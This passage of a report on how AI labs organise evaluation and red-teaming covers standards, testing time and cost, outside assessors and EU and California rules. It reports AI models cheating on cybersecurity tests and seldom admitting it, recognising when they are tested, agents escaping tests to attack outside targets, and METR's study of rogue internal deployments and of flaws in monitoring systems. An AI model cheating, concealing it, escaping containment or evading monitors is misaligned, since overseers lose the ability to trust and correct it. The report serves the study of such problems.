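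More than half of the testing tools used a second AI model to judge whether an attack had worked. None had a built-in way for people to score attacks, and the researcher found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. If 60 of 1,000 attacks succeed but the scorer detects only 40 of them, the team will report a success rate of 4 percent instead of 6. If another team tests the next version with a better scorer and reports 6 percent, its manager may think the safeguards have got worse when only the scorer has changed.

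Some variation in test methods is sensible. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. If the bank fears burglars, it should give the testers lockpicks, and if it fears con artists, it should give them personnel files. Similarly, a test of whether a chatbot gives false legal advice should differ from a test of whether an office assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email. Different methods are a problem when two teams study the same risk and should get the same answer. The Army had a similar problem when its schools wrote conflicting guidance for aircraft that had to fly together. A survey of tools cannot show how often this problem occurs inside AI labs.

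The term "red-teaming" had no settled meaning before labs built large teams around it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues questioned what the practice meant and what role it could play in regulation.

### Can testing become a profession?

AI assurance means checking AI systems and the claims that companies make about them, and it includes both audits and red-teaming. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) studied what would make it a profession by interviewing 15 people with experience of auditing, evaluation, technical standards or training. Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group.

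The interviewees broadly agreed on the purpose of the work, but they named such different methods that the researchers found "no coherent set of activities". They also disagreed about the word "audit". People from fields such as finance wanted to keep its strict meaning, which requires fixed standards and consequences for a bad result. Others used it as a convenient label that clients understood.

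There was more agreement that assessors should know about technology, law and risk management. Few people have deep knowledge of all three, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists. A lab would probably serve its evaluators badly by giving them all the same training and career ladder. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate "tracks", so that people could specialise and still have a career, much as the Army's 1981 plan allowed helicopter mechanics to do.

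The interviewees doubted that certificates alone would improve the work much, and they disagreed about who should issue them. Some also thought that standards narrowed what an assessor looked for. This worry is reasonable in a young field, because a certificate might commit people to methods that turn out to be poor. But most interviewees had experience as outside assessors, so their answers are only indirect evidence about how a lab trains its own evaluators.

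### Red-teamers at work

*Organization Matters* is more relevant to the question of neglect. It draws on interviews with 17 red-teamers from various organisations and found that vulnerable members of the profession were marginalised. It also describes resistance, inertia and mediocrity in organisations, which affected the resources red-teamers received and whether colleagues regarded their work as legitimate. Army pilots had a similar problem with legitimacy when their branches regarded flying as a break from their real careers.

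These 17 interviews are good evidence that organisations can obstruct red-teaming, but they are too few to show how common the problem is. The interviewees included outside contractors, who are in a different position from a lab's employees. The study also did not compare red-teamers with capability staff at the same companies, so some of the red-teamers' complaints might apply to anyone in a large organisation.

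The work can also be distressing, since some red-teamers spend their days prompting models to produce harmful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes their unmet mental health needs as "a critical workplace safety concern" and looks to other professions with similar demands for ways to help. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop on the tension between testing at a larger scale and protecting testers. They argue that companies adopted generative AI faster than anyone developed ways to red-team it responsibly.

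Neither work measures how many red-teamers suffer harm, but a lab does not need better science to limit how long someone spends on disturbing material or to pay for counselling. If it fails to do so, the employer is at fault.

### Standards that are mostly still drafts

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a draft guide to benchmarks in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. Researchers responded in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their findings on the reliability of AI agents. In early December, NIST's list of updates still showed no final version.

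Some of the work is as basic as deciding how to report the uncertainty of a measurement, which other sciences settled long ago. In February, NIST proposed a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty of a benchmark score and tried it on 22 leading models. The method was often more precise than existing techniques. Evaluators were still working on this problem while labs used scores to decide on releases.

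In August NIST published another draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It sets out four stages by which an organisation can design an assessment to suit its own needs. This flexibility is useful to a hospital or bank that wants to check a product, but it will do less to make two labs' results comparable, because each lab could follow the framework and end up with a different test.

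The draft most relevant to catastrophic risk, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on November 24. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for advanced AI. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, compared with what they could manage using, for example, an internet search. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, in the framework it published in April 2025, depends on this kind of help. The company had been using the threshold for 19 months before NIST produced a draft on how to measure uplift. Comments on the draft are open until February 22, 2027.

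Governments have also worked together on standards through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes official institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to define what they want to measure before they begin, and to check a sample of automatic scores against human judgements. A lab could start making these checks immediately, and they would deal with much of the trouble CSET found with AI scorers.

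The guidance also describes a harder problem, which is whether to adapt the instructions to each model. Giving every model the same instructions makes scores easy to compare, but a model that needs different instructions may look weaker than it is. Evaluators learn more about what each model can do if they adapt the instructions, though the comparison becomes less exact. The right choice depends on the purpose of the test, and no head of evaluation could resolve the conflict by writing a rule.

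The network left out the tests that matter most for severe risks: red-teaming, tests of AI agents, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It chose to start with the tests that new evaluators were likely to run first, and it points readers to other guidance on agents and uplift, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody can write standards for these tests. But its members had many unanswered questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they discussed difficulties in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul in July.

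Formal international standards are further behind. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) are publishing a series on testing AI. *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) explains how to apply an existing set of software-testing standards to AI. *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026) has reached a final draft. *Red teaming* became an official project in April 2025 and was still at that first stage in August 2026. ISO/IEC intends it to cover definitions as well as methods for planning and carrying out an exercise.

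Singapore has proposed a further part on testing generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April meeting that considered the proposal. A working group has drafted this part, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*. It builds on the unfinished part about red-teaming, so a delay to that part could also delay this one.

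Evaluators therefore had plenty of official advice by the end of 2026, but little of it was both final and relevant to dangerous capabilities. Even a lab with a perfect career track for evaluators would have had to invent many of the methods it taught them.

### Less time and more expensive tests

In July 2026, some testers were getting far less time than they used to for studying a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also describes testers who share a single connection to a model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a thorough test. Most of the testers it names work outside the labs and depend on a lab's goodwill for access, so the article is weaker evidence about a lab's own staff. However, David Robinson made a similar complaint about the rush between launches at OpenAI.

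Tests were also becoming less useful, because a test on which every model scores about 95 percent can't distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly less dangerous one. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that such scores could also mean that companies were training their models on the test. Cisco built its own test because it had no good way to measure its latest security models.

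Harder tests can be very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, for a more difficult version of a popular cybersecurity test. The new version would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that his company would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the other bidders included the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million, with computing an additional expense.

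An evaluator's budget can affect the results of testing as well as the amount. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability. An evaluator with a small budget could conclude that a model cannot break into a certain kind of system when an attacker with a larger budget could get the same model to do it. A lab that gives its evaluators too little computing therefore risks releasing a model because of a falsely reassuring score.

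There are also signs of investment, including the growth in Microsoft's red-team testing and the pay Anthropic offers senior evaluators. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the American agency has set up a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, which makes it harder to train models for the test. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance in Britain, about 80 of them specialists.

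Informal counts of job advertisements also suggest that demand for evaluators and red-teamers is growing rapidly. These counts are weak evidence because they depend on which websites the counter checked and how they classified borderline jobs, and because a company may advertise a post without filling it. Demand can also rise while working conditions are poor, as in the late 1970s, when the Army badly needed pilots but gave them little prospect of promotion.

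A lab can invest in evaluation and still be short of staff if the work grows faster than the team. The share of the lab's people and computing that goes to evaluation, tracked over several years, would measure neglect much better than the number of vacancies. It would also show whether capability teams were under the same strain.

### Models that cheat on tests

More time and money would not solve every problem, because a model can spoil a test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports what the institute found when it looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of text, within limits on how it may do so. AISI counted any attempt to reach the goal by breaking those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

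AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each run. Staff refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found to see how much it missed. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, unprompted. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some attempts.

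More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its model, so part of the remedy is up to capability teams. Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model whether it broke the rules, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

AISI's staff therefore read the records themselves before they publish a result, which takes time and is difficult when testers have only days. They know of no successful cheating in their published scores, but they cannot rule out that they missed a case. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that specialises in testing AI models.

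Models are also learning to recognise when they are being tested, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite initial countermeasures. The experiment did not establish whether an agent that learns this will behave differently.

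These two problems can distort results in opposite directions, but evaluators cannot assume that the errors cancel out. A model that cheats may seem more capable than it is, so a lab could delay a product unnecessarily. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the lab could release it too soon.

### Is dispersal to blame?

If scattering evaluators across a company causes weak standards, organisations that do little except evaluate should have much better ones. AISI's standards are better in some respects. In 2025 it developed a statistical method for checking AI scorers, the subject missing from the documentation CSET examined. It shares its testing software, and in June 2026 it published an engineering playbook based on its own research tools. Its staff also read its test records by hand. An organisation with permanent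 evaluators has good reason to do this work, while a product team that runs one test before a launch may not.

But AISI and METR both encountered cheating, although neither has capability teams to scatter its evaluators among. AISI also had a serious incident during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' usual filters to measure what they could do in realistic conditions. The evaluation compared seven models over 122 runs.

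This resembles the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI, which builds models, and AISI, which does not, both had trouble keeping agents inside the limits of a test. They faced a tradeoff, since a sealed environment is safer but may hide abilities that appear only with internet access. AISI has since changed its security and says that work remains.

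Better organisation can reduce such dangers but not remove them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for labs and testers, including preparing staff for an incident, checking the systems that monitor an agent, and strengthening containment before work resumes. Someone in the lab has to be responsible for each practice, and a team that borrows its staff for a few days before every launch would struggle to carry them out.

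The comparison with AISI is limited because the institute has government funding and gets access to unreleased models only because companies agree. If it runs short of time, the labs may be the cause. A fairer test would compare several labs that give their evaluators equal time and money but organise them differently, and none of the studies described here does that. This objection applies less to the finding on cheating, because every model AISI tested tried to cheat unprompted, and more testing time would not have stopped them from trying.

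The evidence favours an immature science as the main reason why results are hard to trust, with poor organisation making matters worse. The two causes call for different remedies:

| Fault | What one owner could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Teams test the same risk in different ways | Choose a common method, or have both teams test the same model | Risks for which nobody has a good method |
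| Nobody checks the AI scorers | Have people score a sample of the answers | Cases on which experts disagree |
| Evaluators lack training | Set up courses and check people's work | Disagreement about what to teach |
| Tests are too short | Set a minimum time for each kind of test | Pressure from rival labs' releases |
| Models cheat | Read the records of tests and secure the test systems | Cheating that reviewers miss, and the training that encourages it |
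| Models recognise tests | Make tests more like ordinary use | Doubt about whether a model behaves the same after release |

Time is the hardest of these to classify. The head of a central evaluation office could insist on three weeks for a test only if the company's leadership was prepared to delay a launch. If the office could write standards and train people but had no authority to be heard on a release, it would probably produce excellent test instructions, but nobody would have time to run the tests.

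Because the science of evaluation is immature, a lab also has some reason to let its teams use different methods, as the Army did in its early experiments with armed helicopters. An evaluation office that imposed one method too early could shut out better ones. It could instead let teams try new tests but require every team to check its scorers, keep full records and repeat a few of the other teams' results.

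## Evaluators outside the labs, and laws that require a responsible owner

An Army pilot who disliked the manuals of 1978 had to wait for the Army to change them. Evaluators in AI labs can also look for help outside their companies. Independent organisations test the labs' models and employ their own evaluators, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to set rules for how labs manage severe risks. Either the organisations or the rules might give evaluators some of the four powers of an owning function when their own company has never created one.

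### METR's examination of four companies

METR, the nonprofit that encountered cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in the same pilot assessment, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed each company as a whole instead of testing one model before its launch. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

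Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public report after the companies decided which private facts it could disclose. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

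Outsiders can also find faults that a company's own staff have missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration.

The companies had no right to approve the pilot's public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could leave without explanation before it approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. The companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

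METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms and some of its later decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The omitted claims may have been small, but avoiding comparisons was a loss, because METR had put the same questions to four competitors and a ranking would have shown which company's methods the others should copy.

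### More access and more redactions

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and who own no shares in the company they evaluate.

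METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on November 5 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

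One review had fewer redactions despite harsher terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's August 2026 assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

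As evaluators get more access to a company, more of their evidence is likely to consist of trade secrets. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR does not sell the models. But other evaluators can't check the reasoning or learn much from the method, which limits how much the work can contribute to common standards.

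### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, those teams used their own methods, and for GPT-5 they studied subjects such as deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, describes closer arrangements with four organisations, whose staff would work with some of the same models, training data, source code and monitoring systems as OpenAI's researchers.

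The writer Zvi Mowshowitz sets out what each organisation will study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of their work:

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
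| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks on site from early December |

The fullest account of the terms comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read many records of earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to grant. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

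If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Such access to the committee is a substantial right for an outside organisation, though it does not oblige the committee to act on a bad result.

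OpenAI's protocol also provides for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", usually meaning a required wait before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI approve each team member and screen for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free access to their models, and it uses some of that access for its own research and engineering.

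Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's researchers are still the main audience for its findings.

The assessors can publish reports, but OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses, so the public might see no results for the most capable model Transluce examines.

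Apollo's agreement with OpenAI stops OpenAI from demanding a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how the missing confirmation limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this freedom as an essential part of the agreement.

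OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. A long delay would be harder to justify if it held back a finding until after the launch it should have affected.

### Is this what OpenAI promised?

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts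 Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Whatever OpenAI's reason for firing him, his case shows that outside evaluators also depend on particular people inside a lab, who can lose their jobs.

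OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

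The critics are right about access, at least at Transluce, which writes that its own is "not comparable" to an employee's. How much this matters depends on the question. Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of an alignment test from the test itself and from thousands of records. But to learn whether the test's designers had enough time, or whether a manager had discouraged them from reporting a problem, it would need to talk to staff and perhaps read the Slack messages. None of the four assessments, as OpenAI describes them, covers how the company treats its own evaluators.

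The pilot assessments are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Could outsiders build the profession?

An outside organisation that works with several labs is well placed to spread good methods, because each lab sees little of its rivals' testing. Some common rules already exist, such as AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to describe its working conditions. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare how much access each had.

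Assessors disagree more about how to judge the models. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims, an approach borrowed from auditing in other industries. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing. She says that companies seldom make claims precise enough to check, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

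OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly answers the complaint about vague claims, because Apollo will assess four specific ones, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Cotra's point about methods still holds, because if the evaluators find no subversion, the weak testing standards of 2026 make it hard to tell whether there was none or the test missed it. Her proposal to share the evidence would let other researchers look for mistakes, but the redactions at Anthropic show how difficult sharing may be.

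Outside organisations probably offer evaluators a clearer career path than labs do. Evaluation is the main business of METR and Apollo, so evaluators there don't have to compete for promotion against people who build models. They can also rise to lead the organisation. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate, while few Army aviators of the 1970s could have hoped to represent their specialty so publicly.

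These organisations are small, though, and working in them is not yet an established career. An evaluator who moves from Apollo to METR brings no recognised qualification or rank. Funding is also uncertain, since METR relies on donations and donors can stop giving. Good outside jobs might weaken the labs' own teams by drawing away their best people, although the labs can try to win them back with high salaries.

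Above all, outside evaluators need the labs to give them access. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. METR also tests some American models after their release without the developer's help, but those tests come too late to affect the launch. An evaluator who loses a lab's trust can therefore lose the chance to test its models before release, which is the most important part of the job.

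### What Europe and California require

A lab has less freedom to refuse a regulator. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter requires companies to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation. It separates four jobs: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the managers, and checking that the whole process is adequate. In one arrangement that counts as compliance, a board committee handles oversight, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. At least one other senior executive, who runs neither, does the monitoring.

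This separation addresses the doubt about leaders with a double role. Under it, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety since July, could manage risks, but somebody outside research would have to monitor her. A company may meet the duty in another way, so her post does not break the Code.

The Code is also unusually specific about evaluators. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing, which members might show with a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Companies must give them enough time, model access, information, staff, computing and engineering help. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days in most cases. A lab that signed the Code and gave its evaluators four days would have to explain why that was enough.

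California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is less demanding about how companies are organised. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses outside assessors and which internal governance practices ensure that it follows its own rules. The act does not require a named owner, a minimum testing time or qualified evaluators. A company chooses its own practices and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

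SB 53 also forbids companies to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports and tell their directors and officers about them at least once a quarter. Embedded assessors work for someone other than the developer, so these protections probably do not cover them.

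### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit the California act and the EU Code. OpenAI says the document applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to these legal duties. The document covers the risks of hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It also covers incident response, outside expert advice and reports on models.

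The list of risks is evidence that law can change what a lab has to assess. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion and nuclear and radiological risks from the areas it tracked. The EU Code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation and the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's legal framework now covers them all. None of OpenAI's three research leads has manipulation as a stated subject, so it is unclear who is responsible for it.

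OpenAI's announcement gives less detail about organisation. Its summary of the framework mentions neither the division of responsibility nor evaluators' skills and resources, although the Code has requirements on both. The framework also came out two months before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team. A regulator would learn more by asking OpenAI today who manages each risk, who monitors that person and how long the last round of tests took than by reading a general description of the company's practices.

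### The powers that each route supplies

| Power | Outside evaluators | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standards | Can develop common methods, which labs may ignore | Sets general requirements for tests | Makes each large lab publish and follow its own rules |
| Training the people | Can train their own staff | Expects qualified teams but requires no course | No requirement |
| Managing their careers | Offer jobs and senior posts in small organisations | Requires adequate staff but no route to promotion | Protects some employees from retaliation |
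| Advising the leadership with authority | Can reach a board committee at OpenAI, under Transluce's agreement | Requires oversight and clear responsibility at senior level | Sends anonymous warnings to directors and officers |

Both laws do the most for evaluators' access to leadership and the least for their careers. A lab could appoint a chief risk officer, hire twenty well-qualified evaluators and give them a month for every test, and still promote only the people who build models. This lab would meet the EU Code's main staffing requirements, but its evaluators would have the same reason to leave that the Army's artillery captain had.

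Lawmakers could go further, perhaps by adapting the conditions on courses and senior posts that Congress set for bomb disposal in 2017. But the Army had thousands of soldiers to organise, and a similar law could burden a lab with only a small team of evaluators. It might also fix job titles and qualifications before people in the specialty have agreed on what they need to know.

The EU Code may do more for careers indirectly. It often requires companies to have a model evaluated by independent outsiders as well as by their own staff, which should create steadier work than a six-week pilot. Evaluation firms could then afford to train beginners and promote them over many years. But the labs would probably pay for much of that work, and a firm that depended on their fees would have even more reason than METR to leave out an unflattering claim.
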